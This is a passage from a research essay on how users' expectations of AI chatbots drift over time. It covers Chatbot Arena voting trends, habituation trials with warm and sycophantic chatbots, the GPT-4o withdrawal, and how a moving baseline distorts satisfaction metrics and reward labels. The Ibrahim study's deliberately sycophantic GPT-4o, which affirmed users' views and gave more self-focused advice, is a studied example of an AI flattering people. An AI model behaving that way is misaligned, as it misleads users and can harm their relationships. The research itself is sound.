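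### Harder prompts, changed models or a different crowd?

Models that have not changed can receive worse verdicts for reasons unrelated to people's standards. Chen and colleagues tested four such reasons, mostly by repeating the analysis on votes that the reason in question should affect less.

| Votes analysed | Change in "both are bad" per month (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | +1.71 |
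| Adjusted for the content of the prompt | +1.63 |
| Easy, single-question English prompts only | +1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | +1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | +2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a steady length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | +2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | +1.03 |
| Same voter over time | +1.90 |
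| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

Harder prompts are the most serious alternative explanation. People's requests do change, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that, as months passed, a model trained on earlier prompts lost more often to one trained on prompts from the test period. The Arena log doesn't contain the prompts, but it records each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. One language model assigned all the tags afterwards by the same criteria, so a tag means the same in 2024 as in 2023. Adjusting for all these features barely changed the trend.

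Two prompts with identical tags can still differ a great deal in difficulty. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the unrecorded features of prompts would have to shift to explain the whole trend. If all prompt features together could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes, which is a conventional assumption, the shift would have to be 36 times as strong as the one in the recorded features. If they could explain 10%, a shift 2.7 times as strong would be enough, which is easier to imagine. The best test would be to compare verdicts on the same question in both years. The closest available substitute was a set of prompts marked in the log as recurring often. Their trend was 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that the margin of error includes zero.

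A frozen model, even one with open weights, can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions, its settings or its limit on answer length. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 changes across 189 online model services checked every hour for more than four months, 34 of them in services running open-weight models. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by testing whether the length of answers stayed steady. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their strict test, including gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. Rejections of pairs of these eight also rose, though more slowly than average. The test would miss a change that made answers less accurate without changing their length. But 17 of the 18 most frequently judged frozen models showed a significant rise in rejections, and it is unlikely that so many companies quietly damaged their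 models at the same time.

The Arena's programmers also changed the code of its voting page 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. If a new layout had prompted people to click "both are bad", the share of those votes should have jumped on the dates of the major changes. The share moved by an average of 1.6 points, in either direction, at the eleven major changes, and by the same amount on 36 comparison dates that Chen and colleagues chose, when no major change took place. Only two of the eleven shifts were statistically significant, and both were falls. The dates record when programmers logged the new code, and visitors may have seen it at a different time.

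The remaining possible explanation is that the mix of voters changed. Research on online reviews has found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, so its average rating can fall without anyone changing their mind. Similarly, enthusiasts might have joined the Arena before sceptics did. But individual voters also became harsher over time. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes in the log span at least a month, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a small group who judged the same pair again more than a month later, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a wide margin of error.

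Newcomers became harsher as well. A person casting their first recorded vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than a person casting one in May 2023. Newcomers had no earlier votes on the site to learn from, so they must have brought the higher standard with them, unless the people who arrived later were more demanding to begin with.

Both results depend on the log's use of network addresses to identify voters. People in an office may share one address, so the figures for "the same voter" may include some votes from different people. A regular visitor may get a new address, so the figures for newcomers may include some people who had voted before.

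None of these tests reduces the trend to zero, but several reduce it to about one point a month. These subsets cover different models and months, so the smaller figures could be due to chance. They could also mean that prompts, settings and the page explain part of the rise. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to the judges, but that conclusion depends on how completely they have listed the alternative explanations.

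### What made the voters harsher?

If better AI raises people's standards, voters might judge more harshly right after seeing an excellent answer. Chen and colleagues could test this almost as in an experiment because the site chose the models. They found no sign that voters gave harsher verdicts when the better model in their previous battle had been stronger. When they compared each voter's verdicts only with that same voter's other verdicts, those that followed a stronger model were very slightly milder.

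A slow-moving baseline would explain this. In the adaptation-level formula from the previous section, the speed of adaptation, a, sets how far one experience moves the baseline. Across the Arena, rejections of frozen pairs were 7.3 percentage points higher for every 100-point rise in the average model's rating. Suppose the baseline accounts for this whole association. If a were 0.5, as for the encyclopedia salesman, a previous model rated 100 points higher would raise the chance of a rejection by 3.7 percentage points, which the study would easily have detected. If a were 0.005, the increase would be about 0.04 percentage points, too small to detect even with more than 900,000 votes. By 2024 many voters had presumably read hundreds of chatbot answers, so one more would hardly change their idea of a good answer.

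But the same result would also appear if good answers had nothing to do with the change. Nobody recorded what other AI the voters used. The average quality of the Arena's models rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of anything else that grew over those months, such as the use of chatbots at work or press coverage of their mistakes. The arrival of new leading models doesn't settle the question either. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o appeared a month later.

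Voters may also have become harsher with practice. In any given month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be rejections. These people may have learned where to look for errors, or demanding people may vote more often. Controlling for the number of earlier votes reduces the trend within the same voter from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, so practice on the site could explain only a small part of the trend.

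It is also impossible to tell from a vote whether people's threshold rose or they read more closely. Willison's explanation is that people read more closely and began to see flaws that had been there all along. If so, the voters of 2023 were too generous and those of 2024 were more accurate. If the threshold rose, both groups may have seen the same things in an answer but wanted different things from it. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish the two explanations. To test the effect of exposure, they propose an experiment that gives people stronger or weaker AI for similar tasks and then asks everyone to rate the same saved answers.

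The study tracked how Arena visitors, who met dozens of models from many companies, judged models that did not change while others improved. Its finding is therefore about progress across a whole category of product, and it doesn't show that using a good assistant makes people harder for that same assistant to please. The voters also chose to spend time comparing chatbots and may follow AI progress more closely than most users do, so the drift among ordinary users could well be smaller.

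### Rejections since August 2024

The log ends in August 2024, just before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk based on Arena data, Gostev (2026) reports how often voters rejected both answers in battles between the 25 strongest models. The share fell from about 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and to about 9% in the latest data. On difficult software requests, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

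So if rising expectations once cancelled out improvements in AI, the best models have since improved faster than expectations rose. Standards may still have kept rising, because in the threshold model, rejections fall whenever answers improve faster than the threshold rises. Rejections could fall by half even if people had become much pickier. Gostev believes that expectations did keep rising and that this is one reason rejections went up for a time in some categories, but his figures can't be used to test this because the 25 models keep changing.

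The votes have changed as well. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, hard prompts and coding prompts had become considerably more common by the summer of 2025, making up about 37% and 26% of the total. Since May 2025, a new page has also let people continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both receive the winning answer as context. A rejection in 2026 may therefore mean something different from a rejection in 2023. To find out whether the drift has continued, researchers would have to repeat the study with pairs of models that have not changed since.

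### When the complaints were right

The product had changed in some of the best-known disputes, including the one over GPT-4 in 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of the model in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (The Chen of the Arena study is Zihan Chen.) The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

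It was less clear that the model's capability had declined. The June version tended to add formatting marks that stopped its code from running. Once the researchers removed them, 70% of its programs were correct, compared with 52% in March. It also did far better at questions that required combining several facts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed but not its capability. The first version of the researchers' paper had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer.

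Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 non-prime numbers and still found that accuracy dropped from 84% to 51%. Their results may disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests differed in difficulty. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their non-primes at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that someone whose program has stopped working will find little comfort in knowing that the model could still do the task if asked differently.

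Models have continued to change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's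 own tests didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

It happened again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to Claude Code between 4 March and 16 April. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem forgetful and repeat itself. Later it told the model to keep its answers short, which lowered scores by 3% on one test of quality. By 20 April it had reversed or fixed all three changes. Before Anthropic confirmed the problems, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

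The changes affected only the products built around the models, so developers who used the same models through Anthropic's direct interface saw no decline. Users who complained that Claude Code had got worse were right, even though the underlying model had not changed.

In both years Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in users' feedback. Gradually rising standards make this harder, because complaints can grow even if a product hasn't got worse. On the Arena, verdicts became harsher over many months and for nearly every model, whereas a bug begins on a particular day, in one product, and often has a recognisable symptom such as stray Thai characters. A count of thumbs-down clicks doesn't record symptoms. Anthropic credited its discovery of the 2026 faults to users who had described their problems through the feedback command or posted specific examples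 that its engineers could reproduce.

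## Does an assistant's own behaviour change what its users expect?

The Chatbot Arena votes can't separate an assistant's effect on its own users' expectations from the effect of progress across all AI. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might take its strengths for granted or get used to its faults.

Experiments can separate the effect of an assistant's own behaviour from the effect of news about better models. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, keep each version fixed, and collect ratings for days or weeks. The news reaches every group, so it can't explain why one version's ratings fall while another's rise. It could explain a trend that all the groups share, but so could practice or boredom.

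### Getting used to warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used one of five versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from warm to cold. The researchers made these versions by training a pattern of internal activity that makes the model's answers more personal, then adding or subtracting a fixed amount of it while the model was writing. The warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves, while the colder, "relationship-avoiding" versions were formal and impersonal.

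After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. After the first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions.

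The adaptation-level formula predicts this pattern if each person's baseline moves towards the warmth of the assistant they use. Suppose the warm version has a warmth of 70 and the cold version 50, and everyone starts with a baseline of 60. At first the warm version is 10 points above the baseline and the cold one is 10 points below. As the baseline rises to 70 among users of the warm version and falls to 50 among users of the cold one, both differences shrink to zero.

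But people can tire of a chatbot's charm without acquiring a higher standard. Participants in this trial kept the same version throughout, so its ratings fit both explanations. Researchers could test which is right by giving everyone the same new, moderately friendly assistant at the end of the month. If standards had shifted, people used to a warm version would rate the new assistant lower than people used to a cold version would. If people were only tired of one chatbot's manner, they might find the new assistant refreshing.

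It is also unclear whether people habituated to helpfulness. On average, participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points and a margin of error of about 2, and the difference did not change significantly over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people habituated to the pleasant qualities of the warm versions but not to their usefulness. However, if both versions help equally, users' baseline for help would shift by the same amount in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the shift. A proper test would need versions that differ in how much they help.

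Helpfulness ratings did change in one comparison. Half of the participants discussed emotional topics such as health and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy. Ratings of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones, or about 5 points over the month. People may have come to expect more from these conversations. They may also have run short of problems a chatbot could help with, since they chose topics from a menu of 25 and presumably began with the ones that mattered most to them.

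The warm versions became harder to give up even as they became less engaging. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and by more with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on dependence, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Another possible explanation is reference dependence, since people who are used to a friendly assistant can still feel its loss after having it no longer feels like a gain.

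### The first few days

Ratings can also rise with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a survey about the participant, and the third's had no personal information. In all three groups, participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them rose by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations a session. Their ratings of the appropriateness of its responses stayed flat.

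If each good answer quickly raised the standard for the next, these ratings should have fallen unless something else pushed them up. Participants may have learned to get better advice from the chatbot, or grown fond of it. The trend appeared in all three groups, so random assignment can't identify its cause. The analysis also excludes the roughly 10% of people who dropped out after the first session, and they may have been the ones losing interest. Still, the trend is evidence that users' baselines don't catch up with an assistant within days.

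### Do agreeable assistants raise the bar for people?

A standard formed with an assistant might also affect how users judge other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Participants in three of the four groups had twelve conversations with the same version of GPT-4o about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers set it up to affirm the user's views in one group (the sycophantic version), stay neutral in another and challenge the user in the third. The fourth group used no AI.

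People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to participants comparing the AI with the people in their lives. They asked participants how well each understood them. The neutral group rated people 0.56 points higher than the AI, while the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in social satisfaction passed through this smaller gap. They multiplied the sycophantic AI's effect on the gap by the association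 between the gap and social satisfaction, which gave −0.079 points, or 41% of the total difference of 0.19. The rest of the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that participants' lower satisfaction depended on how close the AI came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did. How well participants felt the AI understood them did not explain it on its own. The researchers argue that sycophantic AI can "raise the bar" for human relationships by offering understanding without effort.

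The mediation result fits this view but doesn't establish it. The researchers assigned the AI at random, but they could not assign the lead, which partly measures how good someone's relationships are. If two people feel equally understood by their chatbots, the one with more attentive friends will report both a larger lead and a more satisfying social life, even if neither ever compares friends with a chatbot. So the lead could be linked to satisfaction through how well people feel others understand them, while the sycophantic AI mainly changed how well they felt the chatbot understood them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them.

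A separate experiment by the same team gives more direct evidence about expectations. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the problem. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations among 592 people), and participants were predicting a conversation they had not had.

It's also possible that some participants' social lives really got worse. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice, and people were readier to act on it. Someone whose chatbot supports their decision not to help a friend may have a worse week with that friend, even if they spend the same number of hours together. However, the team found that one conversation with sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more. The team surveyed the group without AI only at the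 start and end, so the trial can't show whether the sycophantic version lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Akbulut and colleagues found a change that may be related. After five days, people whose chatbot either had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot used the survey were as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The study had no group without AI, so a week of thinking about difficult relationships might have caused some of the decline.

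### Why did feeling understood grow in one trial and fade in another?

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt that the AI understood them slightly better as the weeks passed, especially in the sycophantic group. Kirk and colleagues found that perceived understanding instead fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
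|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20 in four weeks | 12 in three weeks | 5 in five days |
| Topics | Emotional topics or UK policy | Personal dilemmas | Relationships |
| When participants gave the rating | Every Friday | After each conversation | After each conversation |
| Change over time | Perceived understanding fell | Feeling understood rose | Closeness rose |

Memory doesn't explain the difference, because Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain it either, because Kirk and colleagues' warmer versions were also more sycophantic, yet perceived understanding fell faster with them.

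Timing may explain part of the difference. Kirk and colleagues first asked about understanding after five conversations, which is as long as Akbulut and colleagues' whole study, so any early rise would have ended before Kirk and colleagues' first measurement. But the small rise that Ibrahim and colleagues report continued over three weeks, so timing can't be the only reason.

The questions also differed. Kirk and colleagues' measure combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts. A person could feel well understood in every conversation while becoming more doubtful that software is aware of anything. The topics may have mattered too, since people who bring a new dilemma each time may reveal more about themselves than people debating policy. However, Kirk and colleagues report the decline across all their groups. If standards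 for understanding rose during Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, they did not rise fast enough to lower the ratings.

### When a system departs from its own record

People may also judge an answer by what the same system usually does. Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations*, tested this with 101 Italian-speaking volunteers and four decision-support systems (programs that advise people on choices). The volunteers believed the systems were real, but the researchers had scripted them.

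Each system handled ten everyday problems. In one, the participant had to choose between canvas and waterproof shoes for a hot day in Rome when a storm was possible. The participant chose, saw the system's choice, learned which choice was carried out and how the day went, and rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100. Each system produced good outcomes in either six or four of the ten problems, and agreed with the participant in either six or four.

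The outcome itself affected participants' ratings most, with good outcomes averaging 80 and bad outcomes 37. The system's record had much smaller effects, and they were not all in the same direction.

Participants rated good outcomes 4 points higher when they came from a usually good system than from a usually poor one, and rated bad outcomes the same for both. This looks more like assimilation, in which a good reputation raises the rating of a good result, than contrast, in which a good result from a usually poor system would be rated higher because it is a pleasant surprise.

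Participants showed a contrast effect when a system disagreed with them. If the system overruled their choice, their satisfaction was 3.75 points lower when it usually agreed with them than when it usually disagreed. When the system agreed, how often it had agreed before made no significant difference. If this holds for chatbots, an assistant that nearly always agrees with its users may make its rare objections less welcome. But a reputation for being right could help, because when an outcome went against participants' own choice and was successful, they rated it 8 points higher if it came from a usually good system.

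The study shows that a system's record can affect satisfaction, but it is a weak test of how. The systems differed only slightly, with good outcomes in either six problems or four, and participants had just ten problems in which to notice the difference. The averages include ratings that participants gave before a system had any record. Each system also seems to have had its own set of problems, so some of the 4-point differences could come from the problems themselves.

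### Learning what an assistant can't do

Users may respond to an assistant's limits by asking for less. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2023) studied this in a smartphone assistant's logs from 2021 and 2022. They measured how complex requests were by their perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scores 20.4.

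In the first month, new users' requests were 30% more complex than existing users' requests. Over six months, the difference largely disappeared. Some people learned which requests worked and kept to them, while others stopped using the assistant. Requests from new users who stayed had an average perplexity of 7.5, compared with 10.6 for those who left. The study doesn't show how much of the change came from each group.

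Complex requests were nearly three times as likely as simple ones to get an unhelpful response, so an assistant's success rate can rise without the assistant improving if users make fewer complex requests. For example, an assistant that handles 90% of simple requests and 70% of complex ones succeeds 80% of the time when half of all requests are complex, and 86% of the time if users learn to make only a fifth of them complex. Xiu and colleagues infer such a rise from the pattern of requests rather than measuring it directly. Reviewers, not users, decided which responses were helpful, so the effect doesn't depend on users becoming easier to please.

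In this case, people's expectations moved down to fit the product. A user who has stopped asking about snowfall gets a successful answer more often, but gets less of what they originally wanted. The reverse could happen with chatbots. People who discover that a chatbot can do more may bring it harder tasks, and a better system could then fail more often.

Surveys of active users also miss people who have given up. In a sample of about 14,000 users, those who had received an unhelpful response were less likely to come back over the next few days. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and was no longer significant about a week later. Xiu and colleagues show how this could inflate measured satisfaction. If 60% of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, a survey of active users will find that 68% are satisfied.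 That 30-point gap is almost ten times as large as the one they measured. With a gap of 3.2 points, the survey result would be just under 61%, although a user with many bad experiences is probably less likely to return than one with a single bad answer.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o. In August it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company let paying users switch back. It later announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and protests began again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

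A moving baseline could explain some of the anger. People who had got used to GPT-4o's warmth may have experienced a cooler successor as a loss, even if it was better at other things. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen even to people who weren't especially happy with the old model shortly before they lost it.

However, many of them were protesting about something other than the quality of answers. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Losing a companion is different from getting worse service than one is used to, and replacing a familiar tool can disrupt someone's work even if the new tool is better. People also objected to having no choice, and posts that mentioned this were nearly twice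 as likely as others to talk about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed a larger set of posts, in which OpenAI's conduct and trustworthiness came up about as often as people's experiences with GPT-4o, at roughly 15% each.

Some of the first complaints about GPT-5 may have accurately described a fault, rather than reflecting what users were used to. Willison (2025) reproduces an announcement that the system for switching between GPT-5's models was broken for much of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

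It is harder to tell whether the newer models were less empathetic. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave three OpenAI models the same emotional conversations and found almost identical empathy scores, 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but less careful about giving advice. The similar empathy scores might suggest that users were reacting to unfamiliarity, though the scores came from an automated AI judge rather than users, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that most of the protest was about. Two models can also score equally on empathy while differing in humour, length or tone.

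Researchers could isolate the effect of habit by showing unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to regular users of GPT-4o and to people who had never used either model. If the regular users preferred GPT-4o's answers much more strongly than the newcomers did, familiarity would be a likely reason, provided the two groups wanted similar things from a chatbot to begin with.

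## How does a moving baseline distort satisfaction metrics?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a moving baseline can distort satisfaction metrics. It doesn't estimate how real users behave.

### A simple model

Let q be the quality of a system and r its users' baseline. Satisfaction, s, is the gap between them, and after each period the baseline closes a fraction a of that gap:

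s(t) = q(t) − r(t)

r(t+1) = r(t) + a × s(t)

The second line rearranges the adaptation-level formula. The model adds the assumption that people's ratings measure the gap. The table uses a = 0.2 and shows the scores users would give if they had fully adapted before each change.

| Change in quality | At once | After 1 period | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10 and stays there | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
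| Rises by 1 every period | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Falls by 10 and stays there, with losses counting 2.25 times | −22.5 | −18 | −14.4 | −7.4 | −2.4 |

Ten periods after a one-off upgrade, users still have the whole improvement, but nearly 90% of it has disappeared from their ratings. If quality instead rises by 1 every period, the score climbs to 5 and stays there, because the baseline then rises by a fifth of 5 each period, as fast as quality does. In general, the score settles at the growth per period divided by a.

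An assistant whose quality has been 100 for years scores 0 with its long-standing users. Another assistant, with its own long-standing users, has a quality of only 60 but improves by 1 every period, and scores 5. It keeps the higher score for the next 40 periods, until its quality also reaches 100. If it stops improving there, its score starts to fall while its quality is at its highest.

The same holds however quality changes over time. The baseline moves by a times the score in each period, so the scores over a long stretch add up to the baseline's total movement divided by a. The average score therefore depends on how fast the baseline has risen, so the metric tracks a system's rate of improvement more than its level.

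Loss aversion makes the distortion worse. The last row of the table weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, following Tversky and Kahneman, but leaves out the curvature of their value function. If a company lends its users a better model until they have fully adapted, then takes it back, the scores add up to 50 during the loan and −112.5 after it. The total is −62.5, although the users' answers were better for a while and never worse than at the start.

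### If people adapt only partly

The model assumes that people care only about the gap. The research on satisfaction and adaptation described earlier suggests that they also respond to quality itself. A second version, in the same form as Gershman's formula, gives quality a weight w between 0 and 1:

S = w × q + (1 − w) × (q − r)

If w is 0.3, the assistant with a quality of 100 scores 30, and the improving one with a quality of 60 scores 18 + 3.5 = 21.5. The better assistant now scores higher, as it would for any w above about 0.11. But if the improving assistant had a quality of 95, the better one would score higher only if w were above 0.5. A moving baseline is therefore most likely to put two systems in the wrong order when they are close in quality.

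An older questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, found that satisfaction depended on both the value of an outcome and how that value was changing. Change mattered more when the question described the outcome in terms of change. It also mattered more for things people do for their own sake than for things they do as a means to an end. If this carries over to AI, improvement would affect ratings of a companion chatbot more than ratings of a programming tool.

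Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, use the same rule for updating the baseline, and propose that satisfaction follows the logarithm of a system's capability, C:

S = k × log(C) + b

Under this formula, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from 1 to 2 pleases people as much as going from 50 to 100. Ganuthula and colleagues collected no data. They label their graphs hypothetical and call the model heuristic.

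The logarithm and the moving baseline make different predictions. The logarithmic formula contains no baseline, so it implies that people stay equally satisfied with a system that never changes, while the baseline's updating rule implies that their satisfaction fades. If the two are combined by letting q be the logarithm of capability, a system that doubles its capability every period gets a steady score. The paper cites a study by Polyportis that found people used ChatGPT less after eight months. That fits fading satisfaction, but people may also have moved to a rival or run out of uses for it.

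### Thumbs, stars and surveys

A moving baseline affects some metrics more than others. The next table shows the earlier cover letter, which had a quality of 60, and a better one with a quality of 65.

| Metric | Baseline of 50 | Baseline of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb for the first letter | Up | Down |
| Survey score for the first letter | +10 | −10 |
| Does the first letter reach a pass mark of +5? | Yes | No |
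| Difference in scores between two groups of users, one for each letter | 5 | 5 |
| Choice between the letters side by side | The better one | The better one |

A thumbs up or down shows only whether an answer was above or below the user's baseline. A letter of quality 90 would get a thumbs up with either baseline, so the drift would be most visible among borderline answers. Rating is also voluntary. If people rate mainly when an answer surprises them, those who know a system well will give fewer ratings, both positive and negative, and a larger share of ratings will come from newcomers.

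The share of newcomers among survey respondents also affects the average score. Suppose an assistant's quality stays at 100. Regular users have fully adapted and score it 0, while newcomers arrive with a baseline of 80 and score it 20. If newcomers make up 30% of respondents, the average is 6. If growth slows and they make up 10%, the average is 2. The score would fall by two thirds even though the product and each group's ratings stayed the same.

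In *Hedonic Adaptation: The Same Design Scores Lower Every Year*, software usability consultant Jakob Nielsen estimates that an unchanged design loses 2–5% of its satisfaction score a year, or about 13–30% over seven years. He says this is his own estimate, made without published long-term studies. He also says people form their standards mostly on other companies' products. If the baseline follows rivals that keep improving, an unchanged product's score keeps falling, whereas in the model above it settles at 0.

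Another weakness of star ratings is that people can change what they mean by a star. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. On one of them, a site where employers hire people for remote work, the average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%, according to the paper's 2020 working version.

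Better work explains only part of the increase. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from employers' written comments, then applied it to later comments. The comments had become more positive, but much less so than the star ratings. They attribute more than half of the increase over six years to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

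For a time, the site also asked employers for a private rating that workers would never see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave at least four stars in public. Over about nine months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Filippas and colleagues take the fall as a sign that employers were less satisfied, but a rising baseline could also have produced it.

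The researchers attribute the inflation to employers rounding up because they don't want to harm a worker or face complaints. As the average rises, four stars begins to look like a bad rating and does more harm, so employers become reluctant to give that too. A later change at the site supports this explanation. After ten months, the site began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that generally hid which employer had given which rating. Private ratings immediately started to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Workers usually couldn't identify the employer, so fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to hurt the worker's prospects.

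So ratings can rise even while private satisfaction falls. The pressure to rate highly is probably weaker for chatbots, since a thumbs down doesn't make anyone lose work. Filippas and colleagues suggest the same reason for why Amazon product ratings are more spread out. Some pressure may remain, though, since some users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts just to end a conversation warmly.

### Fixed thresholds and pooled labels

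If a company releases an AI system only when its average satisfaction score reaches a fixed level, the quality required rises at a steady rate. In the model, holding the score at 2 takes quality growth of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in every period, or 20 points over 50 periods. Nielsen advises companies to treat a flat satisfaction score as a success, because it means that they improved as fast as expectations did. The quality needed to meet a fixed threshold doesn't rise when the measure is independent of users' expectations, such as whether a program runs.

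Training data can combine labels from several years, and as Chen and colleagues point out, labels from different periods reflect different standards. If answers were equally good in every period, this drift would mostly add noise, because similar answers would get conflicting labels. But AI answers have improved, so the drift can bias the labels against better answers. For example, an answer of quality 60 might get a thumbs up in 2023, when the baseline was 50, and one of quality 70 a thumbs down in 2024, when the baseline was 75. A reward model trained on both labels would learn to favor the features of the worse answer.

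The risk applies to any reward model that predicts how a user will judge an answer on its own, including the one Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions. It is much smaller for a reward model trained on comparisons, as long as the same person judged both answers at the same time.

### Short tests

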